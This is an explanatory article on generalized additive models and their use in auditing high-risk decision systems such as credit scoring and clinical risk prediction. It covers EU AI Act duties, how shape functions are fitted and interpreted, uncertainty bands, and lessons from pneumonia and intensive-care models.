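# Generalized additive models and the auditing of high-risk decision systems

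## What is a generalized additive model, and why would an auditor want one?

A generalized additive model (GAM) is a statistical model that predicts an outcome by adding up a separate contribution from each input. In a GAM that scores loan applicants, one function converts income into points, another converts age, and a third converts existing debt. Each function depends on a single input, so anyone can draw it as a curve, and the curves together with one constant make up the entire model. Statisticians have worked with GAMs since the 1980s, and people who audit automated decisions in lending, insurance, welfare and medicine are now interested in them too. In these fields, the usual alternative is a model that outsiders, and often insiders, cannot interpret.

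Suppose a bank refuses a loan to a 29-year-old who has been in the same job for four years and has had a credit record for only eight months. The bank's model puts her risk of default at about 20%, and the bank lends only to people below 15%. She wants to know what counted against her. An auditor, who might work for the bank, a financial supervisor or an equality body, has wider questions and needs answers that also cover people who have not yet applied. Which facts about applicants does the model use, and how far does each one move the score? Does the estimated risk jump at some age or income for no reason a lender could defend? Would an applicant with the same finances and a different postcode get the same decision?

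It is often impossible to find out why an AI system reached a decision, and therefore hard to judge whether it put someone at an unfair disadvantage. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the EU law of that name, gives this as a reason for the law. The European consumer organisation BEUC makes the same complaint about credit and insurance, arguing in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that people cannot challenge a mistaken or discriminatory decision if they have no idea how the algorithm reached it.

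### Which decisions are high-risk, and what the law requires

"High-risk" is a legal category in the AI Act. It depends on what a system is for, and the type of model inside makes no difference. *Annex III*, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, lists eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Within each area it names particular uses. Four of them, all under essential services, come up again and again in work on GAMs:

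- deciding who is eligible for public benefits, and granting, cutting or reclaiming them
- judging whether a person is creditworthy, or giving them a credit score
- assessing risk and setting prices in life and health insurance
- ranking emergency calls and triaging emergency patients

Car and home insurance fall outside the list, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). So do systems that only set the price of a loan, provided they are separate from the system that judges the borrower, and systems whose main purpose is to detect financial fraud. An insurer that prices car policies with a GAM would therefore have no high-risk duties for that system. Putting a loan officer between the score and the decision does not take a system off the list, because the system's purpose stays the same. High-risk systems are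 allowed, but they must meet extra requirements.

Those requirements fall on the provider, who develops the system, and the deployer, who uses it. A bank that builds its own credit model is both. In the European Commission's consolidated text, *Article 13* requires the system to be transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it properly. It must come with instructions that state, among other things, its accuracy, the known circumstances in which it could endanger people's rights and, when appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups. *Article 14* requires that the people who supervise the system be able to understand its limits, notice when it goes wrong, resist trusting it automatically, and override it. *Article 86* is the most relevant to the refused applicant. If a decision made with the system seriously affects someone in a way they consider harmful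 to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they have a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer of the part the system played and the main elements of the decision. This right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide one, and data protection law has its own version.

None of the three articles prescribes a type of model or requires a bank to show the applicant its formula. Article 14 refers to "the interpretation tools and methods available", which leaves room for an opaque model paired with explanation software. A GAM is one of several ways to meet these duties, so the case for using one has to rest on what it lets an auditor see.

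Most of these duties do not apply yet. Articles 13 and 14 were due to take effect on 2 August 2026. Nine days before that date, the EU published *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, mainly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline by its research service, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. When the timeline was last updated in October 2026, they had published only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. A credit model that a bank puts into service before 2 December 2027 will stay outside the rules until someone changes its design significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have a final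 deadline of 2 August 2030.

The Omnibus did not change Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation. *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* (2026), by the law firm Steptoe, notes that obligations the amendments do not address keep their original dates, so this right has applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only decisions that rest on a high-risk system, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk start in December 2027. It is unclear whether our applicant could rely on the right before then.

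### The formula

In the language of statistics, each input to a model is a feature. Write x₁, x₂ and so on for the values of an applicant's features, and y for the outcome, which is 1 if she defaults and 0 if she repays. A GAM is then any model of this form:

g(E[y]) = b₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

E[y] is the expected value of the outcome, which for a yes-or-no outcome is the probability of a yes. The constant b₀ is a starting score, the same for everybody. Each f is a shape function, which takes the value of one feature and returns that feature's contribution to the score. A shape function can rise, fall, level off or jump. The next section covers how an algorithm finds these functions in past data and what the zero line on each graph means.

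The link function, g, connects the score to the quantity the bank wants to predict. If that quantity is an amount, such as the value of a house, g can leave the score unchanged, so the contributions add up directly to the prediction. A probability has to stay between 0 and 1, but a sum of contributions can be any number, so the model usually adds them up on the scale of log-odds. The odds of default are the probability of default divided by the probability of repayment, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. Log-odds are 0 when the probability is 50%, negative when it is lower and positive when it is higher.

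Here is how the applicant's score might come about, in a model with only three features.

| Part of the score | Contribution (log-odds) |
|---|---|
| Constant | −2.0 |
| Credit record of eight months | +0.7 |
| Debt relative to income | +0.3 |
| Four years in the same job | −0.4 |
| Total | −1.4 |

A total of −1.4 corresponds to a probability of 1 / (1 + e^1.4), or about 20%. Without the 0.7 for her short credit record, the total would be −2.1 and the probability about 11%, below the bank's limit of 15%, so she would have got the loan. If only the 0.3 for debt were removed, the total would be −1.7 and the probability 15.4%, so the bank would still have narrowly refused her. An auditor with the three curves and a pocket calculator could work this out in a minute, for her or for any other applicant, real or invented.

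A contribution of 0.7 to the log-odds always roughly doubles the odds, since e^0.7 is about 2, but its effect on the probability depends on everything else in the sum. For this applicant it adds 9 percentage points. It would add 17 points for someone otherwise at 50%, and less than one point for someone otherwise at log-odds of −5, a risk of 0.7%. An auditor who reads the height of a curve as percentage points will misjudge how much a feature matters to different people.

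The plain formula also has a real limitation. In it, a given level of debt adds the same amount to the score whether the borrower has a salary or lives from one short contract to the next. If debt is in fact more dangerous for people with irregular income, the two features interact, and no sum of separate curves can express that. Many modern GAMs therefore add functions of two features at once:

g(E[y]) = b₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)

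A pairwise function can still be drawn on a page, as a map with one feature along each side and colour showing the contribution. But twenty features make 190 possible pairs, which is more maps than anyone will study, so developers keep only a few. *GAM(e) Changer or Not?* (Zschech, Weinzierl and colleagues, 2022) compared additive models with conventional ones on twelve datasets and allowed one of the additive models ten pairs. Functions of three or more features are hard to draw, and GAMs normally leave them out.

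### One decision or the whole rule

The table above is a local explanation because it accounts for one decision. A global explanation covers the rule that produces all of the decisions. A GAM's curves provide both. The curve for length of credit record shows what the model adds for eight months, eight years and every length in between, and the applicant's 0.7 is its value at one point. A model is globally interpretable if an auditor can inspect its whole prediction rule in this way.

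Different readers want different things from an explanation. *Interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor diagnosing a single patient and an engineer checking whether an image classifier discriminates by race. In lending, an applicant, like the doctor, wants to understand one case, while an auditor, like the engineer, is looking for a pattern across many. That pattern can be unreasonable even when each local explanation looks reasonable.

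Murdoch and colleagues also distinguish models that people can read because of how they are built from models that need explanations extracted after training, which they call post hoc. The best-known post hoc tools are LIME and SHAP. LIME fits a simple model to the behaviour of a complicated one near a single case, and SHAP divides a single prediction among the features. Both start from local explanations, but post hoc methods can also be global. A partial dependence plot, for example, shows how a model's average prediction changes as one feature changes. It looks like a GAM's curve, but a GAM's curve shows exactly what the model adds to its score for each value of the feature. A partial dependence plot averages the predictions of a more complicated model, and that average may describe hardly any real applicant.

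Zschech and colleagues object that post hoc tools show a model's behaviour on only a limited number of cases. However many cases an analyst examines, the model may still do something unforeseen with the next person. This seems right, and it matters more in an audit than elsewhere, because the auditor is worried about how the model will treat that next person. Post hoc tools still have value, since they may be the only option for a model that already exists and that nobody can read.

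An explanation can be wrong because the model fits the world poorly or because the explanation fits the model poorly. Murdoch and colleagues call these two kinds of fit predictive accuracy and descriptive accuracy. They suggest that descriptive accuracy can matter more when auditing predictions, for instance to enforce fairness. Descriptive accuracy is a GAM's greatest strength, because its graphs show the exact functions it uses to compute the score, limited only by the resolution of the drawing.

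A GAM's curves accurately describe the model, but the model may still be wrong about borrowers. If the bank's past data are skewed, the curves will be skewed too. The curves also don't show causes. A contribution of 0.7 for a short credit record means that the model penalises short records, not that a longer record would make the same woman more likely to repay. Murdoch and colleagues also warn against interpreting any part of a model that changes a great deal when the training data change slightly. An auditor cannot detect this instability by looking at a single plotted curve.

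### Between logistic regression and the black box

Logistic regression, the traditional model for a yes-or-no outcome, is a special case of a GAM in which every shape function is a straight line. Each feature's contribution to the log-odds is a fixed number times the feature's value. If risk falls with age, it has to fall by the same amount in log-odds from 20 to 30 as from 60 to 70. Analysts get around this by cutting age into bands or adding its square, but they have to guess in advance where the curve bends, whereas a GAM learns this from the data.

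Deep neural networks, random forests and gradient boosting machines, which combine hundreds or thousands of small decision trees, can let any feature modify the effect of any other. The effect of age on the score may then depend on income, debt, postcode and job all at once, so no single curve can describe it. A GAM allows such interactions only for the few pairs of features its developer includes. Murdoch and colleagues expect readable models to do best where the underlying relationship is fairly simple, and to lose some accuracy on complex data. Zschech and colleagues call it a mistake to think the loss must be large, a dispute that needs its own section.

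An auditor may be unable to read a model because it is too complex or because it is kept secret. If a bank doesn't disclose the curves of its GAM, the model is as much a black box to the applicant and anyone else outside the bank as a neural network. Unlike a neural network, though, the GAM would be readable if the bank disclosed it.

The statisticians Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani introduced GAMs in 1986. They built the shape functions from splines, which are smooth curves made of joined polynomial pieces. According to Zschech and colleagues, the method spread through fields where users had to trust an estimate of risk, such as finance, health care and energy supply. Splines proved too smooth for much real data, which can have sudden steps. In 2012 Yin Lou and colleagues proposed building the curves from many small decision trees instead, and a year later they added selected pairs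 of features. Harsha Nori and colleagues released this version in 2019 as ready-made software called the explainable boosting machine (EBM). Other groups have since replaced the trees with small neural networks, one for each feature. Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues published one such neural additive model in 2021, with special units for fitting jagged curves.

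## How are the shape functions fitted, and what exactly do they mean?

A bank can fit a GAM's curves to its records of past loans using splines, small decision trees or small neural networks. Each method makes its own assumption about what shape a curve can take, so the same records can produce different curves. The same model can also be drawn as several sets of graphs that give identical predictions, so the graphs have a definite meaning only under conventions for choosing among them.

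### Splines with a penalty on bending

Take a model with a single feature, the length of the applicant's credit record. If closeness to the data is all that counts, the best curve chases every accident in the past loans. Wood (2020), in *Inference and computation with generalized additive models and their extensions*, sets out the standard remedy. The developer spreads a fixed set of overlapping bumps, called basis functions, along the feature's range, and builds the curve as a weighted sum of them:

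f(x) = β₁b₁(x) + β₂b₂(x) + … + βₖbₖ(x)

Fitting the curve then means choosing the weights β. Wood's illustration uses 16 basis functions for 100 data points. The algorithm picks the weights that make this quantity as large as possible:

log-likelihood − (λ/2) ∫ f″(x)² dx

The log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the observed outcomes, so it rises as the fit improves. The second derivative, f″, measures how sharply the curve bends at each point, and the integral adds up its square over the whole range. In Wood's example, the integral is 377,000 for the most wiggly of three fits and 2,500 for the smoothest. A straight line doesn't bend, so its penalty is zero.

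The smoothing parameter λ sets the balance between fitting the data closely and keeping the curve smooth. At zero, the curve follows the noise as far as its basis functions allow. At a very high value, it becomes a straight line, and the GAM treats that feature just as logistic regression would. Each feature has its own λ, which the software can choose. Cross-validation leaves out each loan in turn and looks for the λ that gives the best predictions for the omitted loans. Another method, marginal likelihood, treats λ as an assumption about how wiggly curves tend to be, and picks the value at which randomly drawn curves would on average fit the data best. The widely used R package mgcv can also add a second penalty that shrinks a useless curve all the way to zero, according to *Estimating Semiparametric and Nonparametric Fixed Effects Panel Data Models with mgcv* (2026).

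A penalised spline bends gradually, so if the risk of default drops suddenly at age 25, the fitted curve will show a slope there, and the model will treat people aged 24 and 26 almost alike.

### Small trees, one feature at a time

The EBM builds its curves from thousands of tiny corrections. Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje (2026), in *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions*, describe the procedure for a model of where the ground slid sideways in the 2011 Christchurch earthquake. With loans in place of earthquake sites, it runs like this:

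1. Divide each feature into bins, for example credit records of 0 to 3 months, 3 to 5 months and so on.
2. Give everyone the same starting score, the log-odds of default in the training data. If 10% of borrowers defaulted, that is −2.2.
3. Work out each borrower's residual, which is the outcome minus the predicted probability. At the start it is 0.9 for a borrower who defaulted and −0.1 for one who repaid.
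4. Fit a tree with two or three leaves to the residuals, using one feature only. The tree might split credit records at 14 months, because 15% of borrowers with shorter records defaulted. Raising their predicted risk from 10% to 15% in one go would take a step of nearly 0.5 in log-odds. The algorithm multiplies the step by a low learning rate, such as 0.04, and so adds only about 0.02 to the curve below 14 months.
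5. Recalculate the residuals and do the same with the next feature. After the last feature, start again with the first, and stop when predictions for held-out borrowers no longer improve.

Each tree uses a single feature, so all the trees for credit record add up to one lookup table with a value for each bin, which is the shape function. The low learning rate matters because, with large steps, the feature fitted first could absorb an effect that is due to a related feature fitted later. Hsiao and colleagues write that with small steps, the order of the features has little effect.

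The algorithm then fits a small two-feature tree to the remaining residuals for every possible pair of features, ranks the pairs by how much error they remove, and keeps the best. It builds up the chosen pairs in rounds, as it did the single features. The EBM is part of the open-source package InterpretML, whose documentation page *ExplainableBoostingRegressor* gives the default number of pairs as 0.9 times the number of features. A model with 20 features would keep 18 of its 190 possible pairs. The software also repeats the whole procedure on 16 random subsets of the data, called bags, and averages the resulting curves.

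*Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance* (2025) points out that the fitted shape functions are step functions, for pairs of features as well as single ones. An EBM can therefore reproduce a real abrupt change in risk at age 25, but it can also show a small one at 43 because a few borrowers who defaulted by chance fell into the same bin.

Not all EBMs are trained the same way. Since February 2024, the software's default has been to combine steps that take the features in turn with "greedy" steps, which update the feature that currently promises the largest improvement. It also begins with several hundred rounds in which the trees split at random points. InterpretML's *Smoothing EBMs* recommends such rounds to establish a smooth baseline before the algorithm looks for sharp transitions. InterpretML warns that these changes may alter the graphs,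 so an auditor who wants to reproduce a bank's curves needs the software version and settings as well as the data.

### One small network per feature

In a neural additive model, the network for age receives only the applicant's age and returns one number, which the model adds to the numbers from the other networks. In *Neural Additive Models*, Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues train the networks jointly, adjusting all their weights a little at a time to reduce the error of the total. Afterwards, anyone can plot the age network's output for every possible age, so an auditor doesn't have to interpret its weights.

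The shape of the curve depends on the network's units. Standard units, called ReLUs, output zero up to a threshold and rise in a straight line beyond it, and in practice they tend to produce smooth curves. To show this, Agarwal and colleagues took 100 evenly spaced points, gave each a random probability between 0.1 and 0.9, and generated 100 yes-or-no labels per point. The correct curve was jagged, but a network of 1,024 ReLUs still fitted a fairly smooth one after 10,000 passes through the data.

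They then tried units that multiply the input by e^w instead of by w, as a standard unit does. A weight of 4 now gives a slope of about 55, so training can produce a steep jump without very large weights. This network followed the zigzag far more closely. It also fits noise more easily, so developers have to limit this overfitting, for instance by switching off random units during training. On records of intensive-care patients, the two kinds of unit gave nearly the same accuracy but visibly different graphs, which is an example of a wider problem discussed in a later section.

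Neural additive models can also change from one training run to the next. In *Tensor Product Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA Model*, Park, Kong and colleagues (2025) retrained several kinds of model with different training data and starting weights. On all nine datasets, the curves of neural additive models varied 1.3 to 5 times as much as those of the paper's own networks, which have one of the conventions described below built in.

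### What the zero line means

Hsiao and colleagues give an example of why a graph needs a convention. Their model's score is 5 plus a curve plus a pairwise term. Lowering the curve by 1 everywhere and the pairwise term by 2, then raising the constant to 8, shifts every graph but leaves every prediction unchanged. The data therefore give no reason to prefer one version over the other.

The usual solution is centring, in which the software subtracts from each curve its average over the training data and adds that average to the constant. Zero on the graph for credit record then means its average contribution among the people in the training data.

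The refused applicant's 0.7 for her eight-month record is therefore a comparison with the bank's other borrowers. Suppose the bank retrained its model on customers who nearly all had short records, and the curve kept the same shape. Her contribution might fall to 0.1, while the constant rose by 0.6 to compensate. The gap between eight months and eight years would not change, because centring moves the whole curve up or down, so differences between two points on a curve are safer to rely on than the height of one point.

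Centring also makes the constant equal to the model's average score. For a yes-or-no outcome, converting this score to a probability does not give the average risk. If half of all borrowers have log-odds of −4 and half have log-odds of 0, the average is −2, which corresponds to a probability of 12%. The borrowers' risks are 2% and 50%, which average 26%.

Models with three or more possible outcomes, such as triage categories, need a further convention. The probability of each outcome depends on how its score compares with the others, so adding the same curve to every score leaves the predictions unchanged. In *Axiomatic Interpretability for Multiclass Additive Models*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2019) drew six sets of curves for the same three outcomes. All six gave identical predictions, even though every curve rose in one set and every curve fell in another. They developed a correction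 that makes each curve rise and fall with the probability it represents.

### How an effect can hide inside a pair

Centring is not enough to determine the graphs once a model includes pairs of features. Let x₁ be 1 for applicants with irregular income and 0 otherwise, and let x₂ be 1 for applicants with high debt and 0 otherwise. Suppose the model adds one point of log-odds for people who have both, and nothing for anyone else, so that f = x₁x₂. A developer could put this whole effect into the pairwise map and leave the two single-feature graphs flat at zero. An auditor who looked at the graph for irregular income would conclude that it made no difference. But if half of the people with irregular income also have high debt, irregular income adds half a point to their log-odds on average.

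Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, propose moving everything that a single feature can explain out of the pairwise map. They call this purification. Assume that the two features are independent and each splits the applicants evenly, so that a quarter of them fall into each cell. The map starts like this:

| | Low debt | High debt |
|---|---|---|
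| Regular income | 0 | 0 |
| Irregular income | 0 | 1 |

The rows average 0 and 0.5. We subtract each row's average from its cells and add it to the graph for income. The top row still holds two zeros, and the bottom row now holds −0.5 and +0.5. The columns then average −0.25 and +0.25, and we move these averages to the graph for debt in the same way. Finally, the values in the graph for income, 0 and 0.5, average 0.25, and we move that average to the constant.

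The constant is now 0.25. Irregular income contributes +0.25 and regular income −0.25, and high debt contributes +0.25 and low debt −0.25. The map now adds 0.25 for people who have both irregular income and high debt or neither, and subtracts 0.25 for people who have exactly one. Someone with both gets 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1, as before. Someone with irregular income and low debt gets 0.25 + 0.25 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.

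This is a small case of the functional ANOVA decomposition, which divides any function into a constant, single-feature effects (main effects), pairwise effects and so on, up to an effect of all the features together. Every effect must average to zero along each of its features. In a GAM with pairs, every effect of three or more features is zero. The decomposition is useful because every function has exactly one for a given weighting of the possible feature values. Park, Kong and Kim (2025) state this theorem in *Bayesian Additive Regression Trees for functional ANOVA model*.

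But the weighting matters, because each average depends on how many people a cell represents. Here is the same rule, which gives one point to people with both features, under three weightings.

| | Evenly split, independent | 20% have each feature, independent | 40% have both, 40% neither, 10% each one alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| Irregular income (or high debt) | +0.25 | +0.16 | +0.25 |
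| Regular income (or low debt) | −0.25 | −0.04 | −0.25 |
| Pair: both | +0.25 | +0.64 | +0.10 |
| Pair: exactly one | −0.25 | −0.16 | −0.40 |
| Pair: neither | +0.25 | +0.04 | +0.10 |

The predictions are the same in all three columns, but for someone with both features, the pairwise term accounts for 0.64 of the point in the second column and only 0.10 in the third. The third column follows Lengerich and colleagues, who weight each cell by the share of people in it. Park, Kong and Kim weight each feature separately, ignoring the correlation between them. Since each feature still splits the applicants evenly, their rule would give the numbers in the first column. The two conventions therefore disagree when features are correlated, as they usually are in lending.

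Lengerich and colleagues think the right weighting is the true distribution of the population, which a developer can only estimate. They compared weighting all cells equally, weighting them by their share of the training data, and a mixture of the two. In a model of deaths in intensive care, trained with the method that EBMs use, the curve for age barely changed across the three weightings. The curve for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function that appeared in many pairs, changed considerably, including in its shape around a value of 50. It did so even though the method fits single features first to keep their effects out of the pairs.

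The problem was worse in boosted trees that learned single-feature and pairwise effects together. In one such model of Californian house prices, the map of latitude and longitude showed the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean until researchers purified the effects. An auditor who receives graphs from a model with pairwise effects should therefore ask whether the developer purified those effects, and with what weights.

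### How certain is a curve?

If the bank had lent to different people, its curves would have come out differently. Developers often draw a band around each curve to show by how much. For an EBM, the band comes from the bags. InterpretML's *What the FAQ* explains that each bag is a separate small EBM, trained on a random 85% of the data. The published curve is the average of these models, and the error bar at each point is their standard deviation. In the package's example, a model of income, the bars grow much wider above the age of 70, where the data include few people.

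InterpretML calls the bars "rough estimates", and they are too narrow to serve as 95% intervals. They extend one standard deviation on each side, which would contain the true value only about two-thirds of the time even under ideal conditions. The bagged models also share most of their training data, so they differ less than models trained on new samples of borrowers would. For a simple average, the spread between random 85% subsets is about 42% of the real sampling error.

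A full bootstrap avoids this fault by drawing new datasets of the original size, with some cases repeated and others missing, but its intervals can still miss the true value far too often. *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* (Fang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on artificial data, where the true score was known. With 1,000 cases and between 5 and 20 features, 95% intervals from 250 refits contained the true score only 29% to 51% of the time. These intervals were for the whole score, not for single curves, but the result is still a serious warning. Refitting reveals only the errors that differ from one refit to the next, so it would miss an error that every refit shares, such as flattening the same peak.

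Fang and colleagues changed the training so that the model averages its trees instead of adding them up, which let them derive the size of the error mathematically. Their intervals contained the true score about 95% of the time and were five to seven times as wide as the bootstrap's. They also derived intervals for each curve. But their theory covers numerical outcomes, and they leave yes-or-no outcomes, such as default, to future work.

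Splines have better-established bands, which the software calculates from a formula without refitting. Wood describes their coverage as remarkably good on average over the range of a feature, but they may be too narrow or too wide at a particular value. An auditor therefore has no guarantee about the band's coverage for applicants aged exactly 25, for example.

These bands are also pointwise, meaning that each part refers to one value of the feature. If a band has a 95% chance of containing the truth at each of 20 values, and the errors are independent, the chance that it does so at all 20 is 36%. Errors at neighbouring values tend to be correlated, so the real figure is usually higher. Still, an auditor who searches dozens of curves for a suspicious bump will probably find one that is due to chance.

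A band of this kind cannot show that the data are missing something important. Hsiao and colleagues found that their EBM lowered the estimated risk of ground sliding where groundwater lay less than 0.7 metres deep, although shallow groundwater should raise that risk. Only 21 sites in the training data had such shallow water, and the ground had slid at two of them, probably because of a factor missing from the model's data, such as soil type. Resampling those 21 sites might produce a wide band, but it could not supply the missing soil data.

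## What can an auditor learn from the graphs?

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large American project from the mid-1990s that tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals would then admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients, which is cheaper and, for low-risk patients, safer. Neural networks made the best predictions, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the probability that a model gives a random patient who died a higher risk than a random patient who survived, so guessing scores 0.5.) But the project also tried a system that learned readable rules, and according to one of them, patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia.

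Asthmatic patients with pneumonia did die less often than other pneumonia patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment there worked so well. A model that used this pattern to decide whom to admit would have sent home the patients who most needed hospital care.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same rule, though nobody showed that they had. They knew several ways to repair it, such as retraining without asthmatic patients, but they worried about patterns they didn't know about. If pregnant women also received aggressive care, for example, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk, and nobody would have noticed. The researchers therefore chose logistic regression despite its lower accuracy. The regression model had learned the asthma pattern too, but as a single negative weight, which they could set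 to zero or make positive.

Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues trained a GAM with ten pairwise terms on one of the project's datasets. It has 46 features and covers 14,199 patients, 10.86% of whom died. The model's AUC was 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression's 0.843. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, but this time a doctor could see the effect in one of the model's 56 graphs. The graphs also showed lower predicted risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, two suspicious patterns that the original project had missed.

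*The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues, 2025) later measured these effects in the same hospital data. Chest pain reduced the odds of death by more than 30%, asthma by 20% and chronic lung disease by 18%. The estimates varied little between types of model, which supports the old assumption about the neural networks. The graphs showed only the direction of the effects. It took medical knowledge to recognise that the direction was wrong, and knowledge of how hospitals treat asthma to explain why.

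### What to check on a curve

The pneumonia model's curve for age shows most of what an auditor can check by eye. Its direction is plausible, since doctors would expect risk to rise with age. The size of the effect is moderate, as the curve climbs from −0.27 to about +0.35, which multiplies the odds of death by 1.9. A fever above 41.5°C has a larger effect, adding at least one point, which multiplies the odds by 2.7 or more.

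The curve is flat up to age 50 and again above 85. The second flat region is odd because one would expect risk to keep rising. Caruana and colleagues suggest that treatment may work equally well in the very old, that other illnesses may kill them first, or that the model may have failed to learn the increase.

The curve also jumps at 67 and 86. The error bars around 67 are fairly narrow, so that jump may be real. Many patients would have retired at about 65, which could have changed their insurance and how soon they sought care. The error bars at 86 are wider. Doctors may have treated people over 85 differently, or the jump may be an accident of the data. Training on another sample would help to tell which. Above 100 the curve drops, but so few patients were that old that the data are consistent with no drop.

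A curve can cover values for which there are no data. The pneumonia model's curve for heart rate is flat between 38 and 125 beats per minute, which includes every normal rate. Chen, Tan and colleagues (2023) explain in *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* that no patient in the dataset had a recorded rate in that range. For 91% of patients the rate was missing, apparently because it was normal, and the data listed it as zero. The model filled in the range from the dangerous rates on either side, so it adds 0.22 to the score of anyone with a recorded normal rate. This does no harm while hospitals enter normal rates as zero, but if a hospital starts entering the real numbers, the model will overestimate the risk of most of that hospital's patients. An auditor should therefore ask how many people's data each part of a curve is based on.

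The graphs also show whether the score uses a named feature, such as nationality. If the feature has no curve and appears in no pairwise map, or if its curve and maps are zero everywhere, the score does not use it. Other features may still act as proxies for it, as the next section discusses.

### Missing values that look like good health

The P/F ratio measures how well the lungs pass oxygen into the blood. Low values are dangerous, and values near 1,000 are healthy. Chen and colleagues trained an EBM to predict deaths in intensive care. Its curve for this ratio had a deep, narrow dip at about 323, where the predicted risk fell to the level of people with healthy lungs.

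Doctors often skip this measurement if a patient's blood oxygen seems fine, which they can judge by pinching a fingertip and watching the colour return. As a result, 60% of the patients had no recorded ratio, and someone had filled the gaps with the average of the recorded values, 323.6. This placed a large group of fairly healthy people at a value that normally indicates illness. It barely reduced the model's overall accuracy, because the predictions for those people were right. But a patient with a real ratio of 323 would get a risk estimate that was too low.

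Agarwal and colleagues found the same dip with a neural additive model. They explain that one can recognise the problem by a jump in the graph at the feature's average, towards the level of healthy people. Chen and colleagues wrote a program that looks for unusually sharp bends at the average, and it flagged four of the 13 numerical features in the data.

Errors from filling in missing values are easier to spot when the method is crude. Chen and colleagues also tried two advanced methods, which estimate each missing value from the patient's other data. Both gave the healthy patients a range of low ratios, which spread the error over values from 0 to 800 and made it harder to see. The data can therefore be flawed even when the curve has no spike.

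A dip can also come from having too few patients. *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (2023) reports on 10,000 GAMs that fitted the intensive-care data well. At a ratio of about 330, the curve jumped down in 7,012 of them, but in some of the others it jumped up. The suggested reason is that the bin held only about one patient in 8,000, so its height hardly affected the fit. This cannot be the bin that held 60% of the patients in Chen and colleagues' model, so the two teams presumably prepared the data differently. An auditor who sees such a dip needs to know how many patients the bin holds, because filled-in values should be recorded as missing, whereas a jump in a nearly empty bin should not be trusted, whether it goes up or down.

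### Jumps at round numbers

Doctors often begin a treatment when a measurement passes a round number, which can change the shape of the curve at that point. A healthy level of sodium in the blood is 135 to 145 milliequivalents per litre. Lengerich and colleagues studied three sets of intensive-care records spanning three decades at one hospital system. In all three, the risk of death rose once sodium passed 145 but fell again at 150, and patients above 155 were at lower risk than patients at 145. The hospital's use of water and electrolyte replacement also increased at about 150. As with asthma, the curve combines the danger of the condition with the benefit of the treatment, and a model that used the curve to allocate care could divert treatment from the patients who need it most.

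To test whether a jump is real, Lengerich and colleagues replace it with a short straight line and calculate how much less probable the observed deaths become. A large drop in probability is evidence that the jump is real, and repeating the test on resampled data shows how certain the result is. They also search for places where a rising curve turns downwards. They ignore places where a falling curve turns upwards, because a valley usually marks the healthy range.

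An auditor could apply the same test to a credit model at age 25 or 65. But even a real jump in the data does not prove what caused it. Lengerich and colleagues write that prospective studies, which follow new patients, would be needed to show that the treatment thresholds affect survival.

### The highest and lowest possible score

An auditor can also use the graphs to make exact statements about people who are not in the data. Suppose the bank's model from the first section has a constant of −2.0, no pairwise terms, and three curves with these extremes.

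| Feature | Lowest contribution | Highest contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Length of credit record | −0.6 (20 years) | +0.9 (under 3 months) |
| Debt relative to income | −0.5 (no debt) | +1.6 (heaviest debt) |
| Time in the same job | −0.6 (15 years) | +0.5 (under 6 months) |

If the features can vary independently, the highest possible score, the constant plus the three maxima, is −2.0 + 0.9 + 1.6 + 0.5 = 1.0, which corresponds to a 73% risk of default. The lowest possible score is −2.0 − 0.6 − 0.5 − 0.6 = −3.7, a 2.4% risk.

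An auditor can use the same arithmetic to find rules that nobody wrote down. The bank lends only below a risk of 15%, which is about −1.73 in log-odds. An otherwise ideal applicant with the heaviest debt scores −2.0 + 1.6 − 0.6 − 0.6 = −1.6, or 17%, so the heaviest debt means an automatic refusal. A very short credit record does not, because an otherwise ideal applicant with one scores −2.2, or 10%. Time in the job alone can change the score by at most 1.1 points, or a factor of three in the odds.

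These checks are quick because, with 20 features of ten bins each, a program has to look at only 200 numbers, even though there are 10²⁰ possible applicants. But if the model also used age, and the age curve was lowest at 20, the lowest score would belong to a 20-year-old who had spent 15 years in the same job. The sum would still be a valid lower limit, but no real applicant could reach it. Pairwise terms cause a similar difficulty, because the level of debt that maximises its own curve may not maximise a map that includes debt. Adding up all the maxima still gives a valid upper limit, but finding the exact maximum requires a search through combinations.

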